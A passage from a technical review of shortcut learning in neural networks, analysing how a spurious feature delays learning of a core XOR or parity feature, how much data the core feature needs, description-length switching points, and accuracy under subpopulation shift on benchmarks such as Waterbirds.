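The weight on $x_3$ then follows the recurrence

$$w_{sp}^{(t+1)} - w_{sp}^{(t)} \asymp \eta\,w_{sp}^{(t)}\big(1-\lambda-\psi(\bar\gamma^{(t)})\big), \qquad \psi(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

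The bracket is the total pull of the majority, $(1-\lambda)(1-\psi)$, minus that of the minority, $\lambda\psi$. With λ = 0.1, it falls from 0.40 when $\bar\gamma$ is near 0 to 0.17 at $\bar\gamma = 1$, 0.02 at $\bar\gamma = 2$ and zero at $\bar\gamma = 2.2$, again the shortcut's best confidence. The shortcut's weight therefore grows exponentially at first and then more and more slowly.

For the XOR weights, LaBonte and Muthukumar prove the upper bound

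$$\|w_{sig}^{(t+1)} - w_{sig}^{(t)}\| \lesssim \eta\,e^{-c\bar\gamma^{(t)}}\,\max\big(w_{sp}^{(t)}\big)^2\,\|w_{sig}^{(t)}\| + \frac{\eta\,\theta}{\sqrt d\,\log d},$$

where $c$ is a constant below 1 and the maximum is over all neurons. The first term is the core weight's percentage growth per step, and it shrinks exponentially as the average margin grows. The second is a driving term that doesn't depend on the current core weight. It is now so small that, over the whole of Phase II, it adds only about as much as the typical starting weight, $\theta/\sqrt d$.

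The margins slow the shortcut and the core feature together, which limits how much the core weight's percentage growth can add up over so many steps. The proof uses this to show that the total is at most a constant times the increase in $w_{sp}^2$, which is only of order $\log\log d$. Phase II therefore multiplies the core weight by at most a power of $\log d$. Without the shortcut, the same amount of training would have raised the core weight from about $\theta/\sqrt d$ to a value large enough to determine the predictions.

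### Why the proof needs a vanishing minority

LaBonte and Muthukumar end Phase II when the margin $\bar\gamma$ reaches the order of $\log\log d$, because by then training has lasted long enough to learn XOR alone. The pull of a majority example, about $e^{-\bar\gamma}$, has by then dropped to roughly $1/\log d$. Their argument requires the shortcut's weight to grow throughout Phase II, so the bracket in its recurrence, now approximately $e^{-\bar\gamma} - \lambda$, must stay positive. The minority share $\lambda$ must therefore shrink faster than $1/\log d$.

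If λ stays fixed as $d$ grows, $\bar\gamma$ stops at $\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$ and never reaches $\log\log d$, so the suppression stops getting stronger. The minority still adds a pull of order λ at every step, which totals roughly $\lambda\log d$ over a run of about $\log(d)/\eta$ steps. This total is negligible only under the same condition on λ.

The condition is less extreme at realistic sizes than it sounds. At $d = 100$, $1/\log d$ is 0.22, and $\log\log d$ doesn't exceed 2.2 until $d$ is about 8,100. The simulation with λ = 0.1 and $d = 100$ is therefore on the side of the condition where the theorem's description should roughly hold, although the theorem doesn't specify the constants needed to confirm this.

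LaBonte and Muthukumar suggest that, with a fixed λ, the shortcut's weight would overshoot its stopping point and then shrink geometrically, which would relieve the suppression. But in the idealised equations they derive for this case, the weight approaches the stopping point steadily, without overshooting, when there is no core feature, and a growing core feature pushes the weight down. The core feature's growth therefore seems the more likely reason that the shortcut's weight rose and then fell in their simulations with weaker correlations.

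### Two separate causes

The core feature grows slowly partly because the majority margins are large, and partly because the pushes on a neuron's XOR weights cancel once $x_3$ alone determines when that neuron is active. This cancellation began late in Phase Ib. It doesn't depend on the margins and would happen even if every example still had a pull of 1/2.

The recurrences show roughly when each cause matters. In the simulation's setting, the core weight of a typical neuron had stalled by about step 100. According to the Phase II recurrence, the average margin reaches 1 only near step 300 and 2 near step 400, so for about 200 steps the loss contributes almost nothing to the stall.

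Qiu and colleagues prove an exact version of this cancellation for parities. They assume that the part of the network that has learned the core feature gives all examples the same core margin, and they leave out weights on noise coordinates. If each of a neuron's weights on the spurious coordinates is larger than all its core weights combined, the gradient on those core weights is exactly zero.

The factor $4\lambda(1-\lambda)$ therefore applies only to neurons whose activation still depends on other inputs. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's Phase I analysis of the XOR example, the shortcut takes over every neuron at any fixed λ and large enough $d$. This doesn't explain their simulations with weaker correlations, where several neurons with small weights on $x_3$ began to learn XOR around step 500. At $d = 100$, the shortcut's head start is probably too small for it to take over all ten neurons,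 but the proof doesn't cover this case.

### How long the delay lasts in experiments

Qiu and colleagues measured the delay by training a two-layer ReLU network with 100 neurons on parity or staircase features. They used online SGD with batches of 64 and counted the epochs, each of 10,000 fresh samples, until the core correlation reached 0.95. They varied the shortcut's degree and correlation strength, and compared the times with those at λ = 0.5, where the shortcut carries no information. In the parity experiments on complexity, they kept the total number of coordinates at 20 so that the core feature alone was equally hard to learn in every case.

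The initial gradients mostly don't explain the apparent threshold in correlation strength at about 80% agreement. Qiu and colleagues also suggest that strong correlations make spurious neurons harder to unlearn, but their own reduction factor offers a simpler explanation. In the table, the predicted delay is only 4% at λ = 0.4 and 20% at λ = 0.3, but the time needed nearly doubles between λ = 0.2 and λ = 0.1, and at λ = 0.01 it is 25 times the baseline. A smooth curve with this shape would look like a threshold in a bar chart. The match is only qualitative, because the factor assumes that the network learns the shortcut completely before it makes any progress on the core feature.

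The other pattern is that simpler shortcuts cause longer delays. Qiu and colleagues explain this by timing: the network learns a simpler shortcut earlier, so the core feature's gradient drops to its reduced level earlier. Suppose the core feature alone would take time $T$, its progress is steady, and the network learns the shortcut at time $fT$. At λ = 0.1, the total time is then

$$fT + \frac{(1-f)\,T}{0.36}.$$

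This is 2.8$T$ for a shortcut that the network learns immediately, 1.9$T$ for one that takes half as long as the core feature, and 1.2$T$ for one that takes 90% as long.

A shortcut nearly as complex as the core feature should therefore still cause some delay, and in the experiments it did. With limited data, the delay can become a lasting loss of accuracy. When the core feature was a degree-14 staircase and the shortcut a degree-10 staircase, training on 60,000 examples gave a core correlation of 0.76 without a spurious correlation and 0.56 at λ = 0.1. In stacked images where the core feature was cat or dog and the shortcut was truck or car, the core correlation fell from 0.70 without the spurious correlation to 0.375 at λ = 0.05. Some of this second drop may come from the network sensibly relying on the shortcut, as with the blurred bird, because it couldn't reliably tell cats from dogs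 even without the spurious correlation.

The results were steadier for staircases than for parities, where training times varied widely between runs when the shortcut was both complex and strongly correlated. Networks with more layers behaved similarly.

### A shortcut that is stronger instead of simpler

*Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2023) studies a different kind of easy feature. Each input consists of three patches in random order. One contains the core feature, $\beta_c\,y\,v_c$, another contains the shortcut, $\beta_s\,a\,v_s$, and the third is Gaussian noise. Here $a$ agrees with the label $y$ in a fraction 1 − λ of the source data, and the directions $v_c$ and $v_s$ are orthogonal. The two features are equally complex, but $\beta_s$ is much larger than $\beta_c$.

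The network is a small convolutional one, which applies the same neurons to every patch and adds up the results:

$$f(x) = \sum_j\sum_{p}\big(w_j^\top x^{(p)}\big)^3.$$

Let $u$ be a neuron's weight along either $v_c$ or $v_s$. Early in full-batch gradient descent on the logistic loss, Deng and colleagues show that $u$ follows

$$u^{(t+1)} = u^{(t)} + \eta\,A\,\big(u^{(t)}\big)^2,$$

where, up to logarithmic factors, $A$ is at least $\beta_s^3(1-2\lambda)$ for the shortcut and at most $\beta_c^3$ for the core feature. The network learns the shortcut first when

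$$\beta_s^3(1-2\lambda) > \beta_c^3.$$

This resembles the condition for the linear classifier, with cubes in place of squares because of the cubic activation.

The activation also makes the difference in growth between the two features much larger. A weight whose growth rate is proportional to its square stays small for a long time and then shoots up, at a time inversely proportional to $A$. With $\beta_s = 1.5\,\beta_c$ and λ = 0.1, the shortcut's $A$ is 2.7 times the core feature's. If both weights start at the same size, the core weight has grown by only about 60% when the shortcut's weight shoots up. With the same values in a linear classifier, the shortcut's contribution to the output would initially grow only 1.8 times as fast as the core feature's.

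Deng and colleagues prove that after about $1/(\eta\,\beta_s^3\,\sigma_0)$ steps, the network has learned the shortcut, but its core weights are still close to their starting size. Here $\sigma_0$ is the typical size of the initial weights. At that point, the network's accuracy is 1 − λ on average and 0% on the worst group.

The paper describes this as a failure to learn the core feature, but the theorem covers only the period before the shortcut's margins become large. It therefore shows only that the shortcut is learned faster at first, like Phase I of the XOR analysis, and has no counterpart to Phase II. The core feature grows slowly during this period because it is weak, and it would grow about as slowly without the shortcut.

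Deng and colleagues' network would be useful for studying the later period because it has only one of the two causes of delay. The activation acts on each patch separately, so a large weight along $v_s$ can't change how a neuron responds to the core patch, and the two features affect each other only through the loss. If the shortcut settled at its best confidence, the core feature should continue to grow at $4\lambda(1-\lambda)$ times its normal rate and eventually grow rapidly as well. However, they train on a fixed set of examples, so the network might memorise the minority's noise patches before that happens.

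### Slowed or blocked?

When λ is above zero, the reduction factor predicts that the shortcut will slow learning of the core feature but not prevent it. The minority examples keep contributing to the core feature's gradient, and because the factor can't fall below 2λ, the loss alone can lengthen training by a factor of at most $1/(2\lambda)$, or 5 at λ = 0.1. In Qiu and colleagues' online experiments, the networks eventually fitted the core feature perfectly even at λ = 0.01, which is consistent with this prediction.

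LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that the shortcut delays learning of the core feature, XOR, when the minority share vanishes fast enough. At the point in training when the network would have learned XOR without the shortcut, its accuracy on the minority group goes to zero as $d$ grows. The theorem doesn't cover longer training, so it doesn't prove that the shortcut blocks XOR permanently. For a fixed λ, they have only an idealised calculation and simulations, both of which suggest that XOR can eventually overtake the shortcut.

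At λ = 0, the loss alone can nearly stop the model from learning the core feature. No minority example sustains the gradient toward the core feature, and the whole gradient shrinks as the shortcut's margin grows. The model may keep learning the core feature, but more and more slowly.

Within a single neuron, the shortcut can also block the core feature completely. While $x_3$ alone determines when the neuron is active, the gradient doesn't push its XOR weights in a consistent direction, whatever λ is. Qiu and colleagues point out that a small network might therefore never learn the core feature, because neurons that have learned the shortcut use up its capacity. They don't test this, and their networks of 100 neurons had spare capacity.

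Waterbirds may be a practical example of blocking. Qiu and colleagues report that a ResNet50 trained on it from random weights doesn't learn the birds at all, whereas one that starts from weights trained on other images does. But the cause may instead be that the training set is too small for a network to learn to tell the birds apart from scratch on any background.

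## How much data does the core feature need?

Online SGD uses fresh examples at every step, so learning the core feature more slowly also takes more data. The baseline for comparison is the number of examples needed to learn XOR when $x_3$ is noise.

### XOR without a shortcut

Glasgow proves an upper limit on this number. For some constant $C$ and large enough $d$, let $\theta = 1/\log^C d$ set the scale of the initial weights. Training then works with batches of at least $d/\theta$ examples, between $1/\theta$ and $d^C$ neurons, and a learning rate η between $d^{-C}$ and θ. Within $C\log(d)/\eta$ steps, the network reaches an average loss on new examples that tends to zero as $d$ grows. With the smallest batches and the largest learning rate, the total number of examples is at most

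$$\frac{d}{\theta}\cdot\frac{C\log d}{\theta} = C\,d\,\log^{2C+1} d.$$

The factor $d$ comes from the batch size, which has to be that large because the gradient on the XOR weights is weak. One factor of $\log d$ comes from how small the XOR weights are at the start. They begin at about $\theta/\sqrt d$ and, by Glasgow's gradient formula, grow at a rate of about 0.40 per unit of training time, so they need about $1.25\log d$ units to catch up with the noise weights.

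The same growth rates give a rough estimate for the simulation settings used so far ($d = 100$, η = 0.05, θ = 0.01). The XOR weights catch up with the noise after about 115 steps, and the margins reach 1 after roughly 290 more. With batches of 5,000, these steps use about two million examples.

This is far more than the problem requires in principle. There are 4,950 pairs of coordinates, and each example rules out about half of the wrong ones, so an exhaustive search would find the right pair from about 20 examples. But the search relies on knowing that the label is a product of two coordinates. SGD from random starting weights behaves the same way if the inputs are rotated, and Glasgow shows that any method with this property needs at least about $d$ examples, up to logarithmic factors. Kernel methods, which fit only output weights on top of fixed features, need about $d^2$.

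The shortcut's advantage in data is small here. Glasgow cites a conjecture by Abbe and colleagues that SGD needs about $d^{\max(L-1,\,1)}$ examples, again up to logarithmic factors, where the "leap" $L$ is the largest number of new coordinates that the network has to discover together. The leap is 1 for the shortcut $x_3$ and 2 for XOR, so the exponent is 1 for both. With batches of equal size, the network learns the shortcut after about $\log\log d$ units of training time and XOR after about $\log d$. A parity of four coordinates has a leap of 4 and would need about $d^3$ examples, so the network would learn a linear shortcut long before the parity.

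In these data, every example lies well away from the boundary between the classes. Braun and Imaizumi (2026), in *Neuron Block Dynamics for XOR Classification with Zero-Margin*, instead use Gaussian inputs with the label $-\mathrm{sgn}(x_1x_2)$, which puts many examples arbitrarily close to the boundary. They prove that SGD still needs only $d$ times a power of $\log d$ examples to classify nearly all inputs beyond any fixed distance from the boundary. But their bound on the average loss shrinks only like $1/\sqrt{\log\log d}$, which is still 0.62 when $d$ is a million.

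### The same budget with the shortcut present

LaBonte and Muthukumar's main theorem includes the shortcut again. Its conditions are far stricter than those in their simulation, as the table shows. The third column gives the value of each condition at $d = 100$, with constant factors ignored and the proof's large constant $C$ set to only 1.

| quantity | condition in the proof | at d = 100 | simulation |
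|---|---|---|---|
| minority share λ | far below 1/log d | 0.22 | 0.1 |
| initial scale θ | far below 1/log^(5C) d | 0.0005 | 0.01 |
| number of neurons | above about log^5 d | 2,100 | 10 |
| batch size, Phase I | far above d log^(7C) d | 4.4 million | 5,000 |
| batch size, Phase II | far above d log^6(d)/θ² | 4 trillion | 5,000 |

The learning rate must also be small enough that each neuron's output weight stays almost exactly as large as its weight on $x_3$ throughout Phase II. Under these conditions, with high probability, accuracy after training is at least $1 - d^{-C}$ on the majority group and at most $d^{-C}$ on the minority group.

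Since λ tends to zero, overall accuracy on the source distribution tends to 100%. A test set drawn from the source would not show that the network had failed to learn XOR.

The initial scale θ affects both the number of steps and the batch size. If θ is one over a power of $\log d$, each batch needs $d$ times a power of $\log d$ examples, and so does the whole run. This is the same order as the number of examples Glasgow uses for XOR alone, though the number of steps is smaller than in her bound by a factor of about $\log\log d$. If θ is instead one over a power of $d$, the number of steps is of order $\log(d)/\eta$, as in her theorem, but the batches must be much larger, with more than $d^2\log^6 d$ examples each at $\theta = 1/\sqrt d$. In this second case, the network fails even with far more data than XOR alone requires.

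"The same budget" therefore means the same up to powers of $\log d$. This imprecision matters because the shortcut's advantage consists of logarithmic factors, and training longer by another factor of $\log d$ might change the outcome.

The theorem also covers only a single pass through the data. For networks that reuse a fixed training set, it is uncertain how many examples the core feature needs even without a shortcut. Glasgow points out that the usual proof method would show that the gradient on the training set stays close to the true gradient for all possible weights, which takes at least about $d^2$ examples.

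### Too few minority examples, or too small a share?

When λ is small, the network sees few minority examples in total, and they also make up a small share of every batch. The two theorems together suggest which of these causes the failure, but the inference that follows is not in either paper.

If we keep every minority example from the $n$ examples of a failing run, and keep each majority example with probability $\lambda/(1-\lambda)$, about $2\lambda n$ examples remain, half from each group. In this subset, $x_3$ is a coin flip independent of $x_1$ and $x_2$, so the data have exactly the distribution that Glasgow's theorem assumes. SGD can learn XOR from them if $2\lambda n$ is at least the number of examples her theorem requires.

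LaBonte and Muthukumar's conditions set a minimum batch size but no maximum. Suppose λ = $1/\log^2 d$. The network still fails if every batch is enlarged by a sufficiently high power of $\log d$, even though the balanced subset then contains enough examples to learn XOR and the network has seen all of them. In this case, the failure must come from the minority examples' small share of each batch rather than their number, because that small share lets the shortcut take over.

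The inference holds only if λ shrinks no faster than some power of $1/\log d$. The theorem also allows λ = $1/d$, in which case a sample of $d$ times a power of $\log d$ examples contains only a power of $\log d$ balanced ones. XOR needs roughly $d$ balanced examples, so the sample size is also too small.

In the simulation's setting, the inference looks plausible but isn't certain. At λ = 0.1, two million examples leave 400,000 after balancing, or 400 batches of 1,000. The initial push on the XOR weights, $0.04\,|a|$, would be a little less than twice the sampling error of such a batch. Because these errors partly cancel over many steps, SGD could probably still learn XOR. (Discarding majority examples is also a known remedy for shortcuts.)

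### How long a fixed minority share takes

For λ that doesn't vanish, the evidence consists of simulations and a simplified calculation. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations with $d = 100$ and weaker correlations, some neurons began to learn XOR at step 500, when the network had seen 2.5 million examples. In their networks with 50 neurons, the average margin on the minority group was strongly negative at small λ. At larger λ it eventually became positive, and the network classified both groups perfectly, although the weights on $x_3$ never disappeared.

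The calculation follows a single representative neuron to find when its core weight $w_{sig}$ exceeds its shortcut weight $w_{sp}$. The neuron's output weight $a$ is as large as $w_{sp}$, and its margins are $|a|(w_{sig} + w_{sp})$ in the majority group and $|a|(w_{sig} - w_{sp})$ in the minority group. The minority margin therefore becomes positive exactly when $w_{sig}$ exceeds $w_{sp}$.

Start at the point where the shortcut has stopped growing. Its squared weight then equals its best confidence,

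$$\gamma^\star = \log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}.$$

In the idealised model, the core weight grows at a rate of $a^2$ times the total pull of the examples. That pull is $2\lambda(1-\lambda)$ at this point, and $a^2 = \gamma^\star$. As long as the core weight is small, it therefore grows exponentially at the rate

$$R = 2\lambda(1-\lambda)\,\gamma^\star.$$

From a starting value $w_0$, it reaches the shortcut's weight $\sqrt{\gamma^\star}$ after a time

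$$\tau^\star = \frac{\log(\sqrt{\gamma^\star}/w_0)}{R}.$$

For $w_0 = 0.01$ this gives the following values. The last two columns use the simulation's learning rate of 0.05 and batches of 5,000.

| λ | γ* | R | crossing time τ* | steps | minority examples seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 0.40 | 13 | 250 | 126,000 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.091 | 59 | 1,180 | 59,000 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 0.014 | 404 | 8,070 | 40,000 |

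The time the shortcut needs to reach its stopping point adds another 11 to 13 units in all three cases if its weight starts at 0.01. LaBonte and Muthukumar argue that ignoring the core weight's effect on the margins changes the crossing time only by an amount that doesn't depend on $w_0$, because the effect is negligible until shortly before the crossing.

When λ falls by a factor of 100, the crossing time grows by a factor of 32, but the number of minority examples seen by then falls by a factor of only 3. In this model, the core feature needs a roughly constant number of minority examples, which take longer to accumulate when λ is smaller. This is compatible with the argument about balancing, because a small minority share slows learning during a run of fixed length, but a longer run can make up for it.

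The dimension enters only through $w_0$, which is of order $\theta/\sqrt d$ up to powers of $\log d$. At any fixed λ, the crossing therefore takes time of order $\log d$, just as XOR alone does, with a constant that grows like $1/(\lambda\log\frac1\lambda)$. If the same rate held at λ = $1/\log^2 d$, where the theorem proves failure, about two more factors of $\log d$ in training time would be enough for XOR to dominate. The total amount of data would still be $d$ times a power of $\log d$.

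The exact values are doubtful for two reasons. First, the model uses an upper bound on the core weight's growth from Phase II as the actual growth. This leaves out the cancellation inside neurons that $x_3$ alone switches on and off, so the real crossing could come much later, or never in some neurons. Second, the formula fails for weak correlations. $R$ peaks near λ = 0.18 and falls to zero at λ = 1/2, which would mean that XOR never overtakes a shortcut that is pure noise. This happens because the model ties the neuron's output weight to its weight on $x_3$, so a useless shortcut leaves the neuron with no output weight. The values are best read as showing how the delay grows when λ is small.

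### Choosing the feature that saves bits

Marty and colleagues arrive at a required amount of data without following any weights. In their account, training picks the predictor $p$ with the smallest description length, which for $N$ examples is on average

$$L(p) + N\,h(p).$$

As a function of $N$ this is a straight line. Its starting height is $L(p)$, the cost of the predictor itself, and its slope is $h(p)$, the number of bits that each label still needs. A shortcut starts lower and rises faster than the core feature. The lines cross where the two totals are equal:

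$$N = \frac{L(\text{core}) - L(\text{shortcut})}{h(\text{shortcut}) - h(\text{core})}.$$

Below this switching size the shortcut gives the shorter description, and above it the core feature does.

In the XOR example, the core feature determines the label, so $h(\text{core}) = 0$. Someone who knows only $x_3$ still needs

$$h(\text{shortcut}) = -\lambda\log_2\lambda - (1-\lambda)\log_2(1-\lambda)$$

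bits per label. At λ = 0.1 this is 0.469, which is the shortcut's lowest possible loss of 0.325 converted to bits. Suppose, for illustration, that the core feature takes 5,000 more bits to describe than the shortcut.

| λ | bits per label with the shortcut | switching size | minority examples among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.469 | 10,700 | 1,070 |
| 0.01 | 0.081 | 61,900 | 620 |
| 0.001 | 0.011 | 438,000 | 440 |

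The number of minority examples again varies much less than λ does. For small λ, the switching size and the idealised crossing time both grow like $1/(\lambda\log\frac1\lambda)$. They agree partly because, in both accounts, only the minority examples count against the shortcut, and each counts for more when the shortcut's predictions are more confident. But the logarithm in the crossing time also depends on the assumption about output weights that fails at λ = 1/2, so the match may be partly a coincidence.

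The result depends heavily on how we measure $L$. With a code that only names the coordinates, the gap is 5.7 bits, and the switching size at λ = 0.1 would be only 12 examples. An exhaustive search might well switch at about that size, but SGD does not switch anywhere near it.

The formula also shows how many bits a core feature can take to describe before a given dataset is too small for it. Waterbirds has 4,795 training images and λ = 0.05. If the background were a perfectly clear cue, each label would still need 0.286 bits once the background was known. Using the bird would then give a shorter total description only if the bird feature took less than about 1,370 bits more to describe than the background feature. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining helps because the network has already learned part of a complex feature from other data. This would fit the finding that a ResNet50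 failed to learn the birds when it started from random weights.

### The test on coloured digits

To test the account, Marty and colleagues trained networks on coloured images of handwritten digits, labelled by whether the digit was at least 5. The networks had two hidden layers of 256 neurons each. In the basic version, the digit always determined the label, and the colour disagreed with the label in a quarter of the images (λ = 0.25). For each dataset size, they trained new networks from random weights and averaged the results over ten runs for sizes up to 500 and three runs for larger sizes.

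A network's reliance on a feature was measured by the drop in accuracy when that feature was shuffled across the test images. The observed switching size is the dataset size at which the drop for the digit overtakes the drop for the colour. As predicted, networks trained on small datasets relied on colour, and those trained on larger ones relied on the digit.

The predictions allow for partly learned features. A network that has learned only the digits' rough shapes has a smaller $L$ and a larger $h$ than one that recognizes them accurately. Suppose the rough predictor's $L$ is 1,000 bits larger than the shortcut's, and its $h$ is 0.3 bits per label. At λ = 0.1 it overtakes the shortcut at about 5,900 examples, well before the 10,700 at which the full core feature would. Marty and colleagues therefore compare the full range of partly trained predictors for each feature and take the one with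 the smallest $L + Nh$ at every $N$.

They repeated the comparison while varying the reliability of the colour and the digit and the complexity of a third feature, the watermark. The settings in Marty and colleagues' published code confirm this. Across all configurations, the predicted and observed switching sizes had a correlation of 0.976, and most predictions were close to the observed sizes. When the colour was less reliable, the model switched to the digit with less data, as the formula predicts.

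This is strong agreement for such a simple theory, but the prediction relies on measured learning curves from the same kind of network trained on one feature at a time. The experiment shows that these separate curves predict which feature the network will rely on when several are present. It doesn't explain why the digit takes more examples to learn than the colour. The theory also predicts a sudden jump in reliance, whereas the networks changed gradually around the predicted point. Marty and colleagues attribute the gradual change to predictors that use both features at once.

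### When more data favours the spurious feature

More data can also lead a network away from the core feature, as it did when Marty and colleagues added watermarks to the digit images. In this version, they flipped 15% of the labels, so the digit could predict at most 85% of them. The images came equally from two environments with opposite colour codes, so colour had no overall correlation with the label. Each environment had its own 50 random watermark patterns, and each image carried one from its environment's set. A network that had memorised all 100 patterns could identify the environment from the watermark, then combine it with the colour to infer every label, including the flipped ones.

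Each label takes another 0.61 bits to encode once the digit is known, but none once the watermark and colour are both known. With enough data, the total saving exceeds the number of bits needed to describe the patterns, which explains why the networks switched to the watermark. Adding patterns should delay the switch, because it raises $L$ without changing the saving per label.

The core feature can therefore be favoured only when the number of examples falls within a certain range. Suppose a simple shortcut takes 1,000 bits to describe and leaves 0.9 bits per label to encode, the core feature takes 6,000 bits and leaves 0.61, and a complex spurious feature takes 20,000 bits and leaves 0. The core feature then gives the shortest total description between about 17,200 and 23,000 examples. If the complex feature took only 15,000 bits, this range would vanish, and the shortest description would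 switch directly from the simple shortcut to the complex feature as the number of examples grew.

Marty and colleagues infer that limiting the training data can act as regularisation. This applies only when the core feature is an imperfect predictor in the source, like the blurred bird. If the core feature determines the label, as XOR does, no spurious feature can leave fewer bits per label, so the amount of training data has no upper limit.

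### Two meanings of "more data"

In LaBonte and Muthukumar's setting, training can use more data through larger batches or more steps. Larger batches make each gradient more accurate, but once the sampling noise is small, they hardly change the path that training takes. A run of the same length with batches a thousand times larger would still end up relying on the shortcut. Judging by the idealised crossing time, more steps would change the outcome because they give the XOR weights time to grow.

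Marty and colleagues train each network on a fixed dataset until its loss stops improving. A larger $N$ means more distinct examples, and the claim is about which predictor training converges to, however long that takes. Another hundred passes over the same 5,000 examples wouldn't increase $N$ and might only help the network memorise the minority examples.

The theorem, in which SGD fails on millions of XOR examples, is compatible with the description-length formula, which puts the switch to the core feature at 10,700 examples. The formula has no term for training time, and the theorem covers only the period before training has settled. A network can therefore have enough data to favour the core feature but not have trained long enough to learn it.

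The digit experiment doesn't completely separate these two requirements. Training stopped once three passes in a row through the data brought too little improvement. With batches of 64, three passes take about 23 steps for 500 examples but about 470 for 10,000, so networks with more data also had more steps to get past a temporary plateau where they relied on the colour. Training for the same large number of steps at every dataset size would show how much of the switch comes from the extra examples alone.

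## When does the shortcut fail on the target data?

If a network still relies on the shortcut when training stops, whether it does badly on the target depends on how the target differs from the source. The simplest difference is a change in the sizes of the groups.

### When only the group proportions change

Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, define a subpopulation shift as one in which the share of each group differs between source and target, but the distribution of inputs and labels within each group stays the same. The Waterbirds dataset fits this definition.

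A trained network then has the same accuracy on each group in the source and in the target. Its overall accuracy on the target is the average of the group accuracies, weighted by the target's proportions:

$$A_T = (1-\lambda_T)\,A_{maj} + \lambda_T\,A_{min}.$$

Putting λ in place of λ_T gives the accuracy on the source, $A_S$. The difference between the two is

$$A_S - A_T = (\lambda_T - \lambda)(A_{maj} - A_{min}).$$

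The drop in accuracy equals the change in the minority share multiplied by reliance on the shortcut, which Qiu and colleagues measure using the spurious correlation.

The table shows the formula's results for three predictors when the source has λ = 0.05. The first is the pure shortcut, which outputs $x_3$. The second is a network that mixes the two features. The third uses only the core feature but detects it imperfectly.

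| predictor | majority | minority | source (λ = 0.05) | λ_T = 0.5 | λ_T = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pure shortcut | 100% | 0% | 95% | 50% | 10% |
| mixed network | 99% | 30% | 95.6% | 64.5% | 36.9% |
| core feature only | 94% | 94% | 94% | 94% | 94% |

A weighted average can't be lower than its smallest term, so changing the group proportions can't reduce accuracy below worst-group accuracy. Accuracy falls to that level when the target data consists entirely of the worst group.

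With more than two groups, the target accuracy is still the sum of each group's share times its accuracy, but λ_T alone may not describe the shift. It nearly does in Waterbirds, where landbirds make up 77% of the minority pictures in the training set and 78% in the test set, so almost nothing changes except the minority share.

### When the shortcut is harmless or useful

Suppose the alternative to the pure shortcut is a core predictor with accuracy $c$ in both groups. The shortcut's accuracy on the target is 1 − λ_T, so it is the better choice as long as

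$$\lambda_T < 1 - c.$$

The shortcut is never better than the exact XOR network, for which $c = 1$. The shortcut does better than the 94% predictor in the table when λ_T is below 0.06. The mixed network does better than that predictor when λ_T is below $(A_{maj}-c)/(A_{maj}-A_{min})$, which is 0.07 here.

The relevant $c$ is the accuracy of a core predictor that can be trained on the available data. In Qiu and colleagues' stacked images, the core correlation of 0.70 for cats and dogs corresponds to an accuracy of about 85%. A network that perfectly recognised the vehicles and ignored the animals would therefore beat the core predictor on any target with λ_T below 0.15.

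The shortcut is therefore useful when the core feature is hard to detect and the correlation mostly holds in the target, as with the blurred bird. It is harmless when its weight is too small to change any prediction, as in the equal-sized linear example. It does no additional harm when the target has the same proportions as the source. Above λ_T = 0.5, a classifier that uses only the shortcut is less accurate than random guessing.

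However, the break-even point is based on average accuracy, which doesn't show where the errors fall. At λ_T = 0.05, the mixed network is wrong on 4.5% of examples, but 79% of those errors are in the minority group, which makes up 5% of the data. If the groups consist of people, good average accuracy may not justify using the shortcut.

### What the source data leave open

Developers usually choose between models by their accuracy on held-out source data, which have the same λ as the training set. This would rank the core predictor last of the three in the table, behind even the pure shortcut, although the core predictor is by far the most accurate at λ_T = 0.5.

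Tanaka and colleagues measured a similar reversal outside image recognition. Their models predict how often one optimisation algorithm beats another on a problem, using features computed from a sample of the problem's values. Both algorithms use only the order of the values, so stretching the values unevenly while preserving their order changes features computed from the values but not the outcome. On the original test problems, a model using features computed from the values had an $R^2$ (a score whose maximum is 1) of 0.85, and one using features computed from the ranks had 0.66. On the stretched problems, the first model's score fell to 0.23 and the second's stayed at 0.66. This shift changes the features rather than the group proportions, but choosing a model by validation on the original problems would again have led to the wrong choice.

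Someone who knows the spurious feature of every source example can estimate the two group accuracies separately, but the estimate for a small group is imprecise. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) uses a Waterbirds validation set whose group proportions roughly match the source's, and only 13 of its 1,199 pictures show waterbirds on land. If a network's true accuracy on this group were 75%, the estimate would have a standard error of 12 percentage points.

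Even exact group accuracies don't determine the accuracy on the target, because the same source is compatible with any λ_T from 0 to 1. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, describe the standard response, which is to assume nothing about the target's proportions and judge a network by its worst group. Their framework also allows a limit on how far the proportions can move, if outside knowledge supports one. If λ_T can't exceed 0.15, the mixed network's accuracy on the target is guaranteed to be at least about 89%, compared with 30% without a limit.

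Unlabelled target data can help estimate how often the shortcut fails if a reliable core predictor already exists. In the XOR example, the fraction of target inputs where $x_3$ differs from $-x_1x_2$ equals λ_T. But this requires knowing which feature is the core one, and the source data may not be enough to identify it.

At λ = 0, $x_3$ equals $-x_1x_2$ in every source example. The source data are therefore the same whether the true rule is $-x_1x_2$ or $x_3$, so training produces the same network either way. On target inputs where the two features disagree, each prediction is right under exactly one rule, so the network's accuracies under the two rules add up to 100%. No training method can guarantee more than 50% on these inputs without outside knowledge. Simplicity bias favors $x_3$, which gives wrong predictions on these inputs if the true rule is $-x_1x_2$.

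Minority examples show which feature will stay reliable on the target only if we also assume that the core feature determines the label. Suppose two features, each a single coordinate, both agree with the label in 95% of the source and make their errors independently. Swapping them leaves the source distribution unchanged, so source data can't show which one will stay reliable. Perfect agreement with the source labels doesn't prove that a feature is core either, because with enough data a network may adopt complex environment cues that fit those labels better than the core feature does.

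### Ordinary training on Waterbirds and CelebA

The most recent figures for ordinary training come from two papers that both use a ResNet50 pretrained on other images. Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *SAGE*, give these group sizes for the two most common benchmarks:

| group | training images | test images |
|---|---|---|
| landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 |
| landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 |
| waterbird on land | 56 | 642 |
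| waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 |
| woman, not blond | 71,629 | 9,767 |
| man, not blond | 66,874 | 7,535 |
| blond woman | 22,880 | 2,480 |
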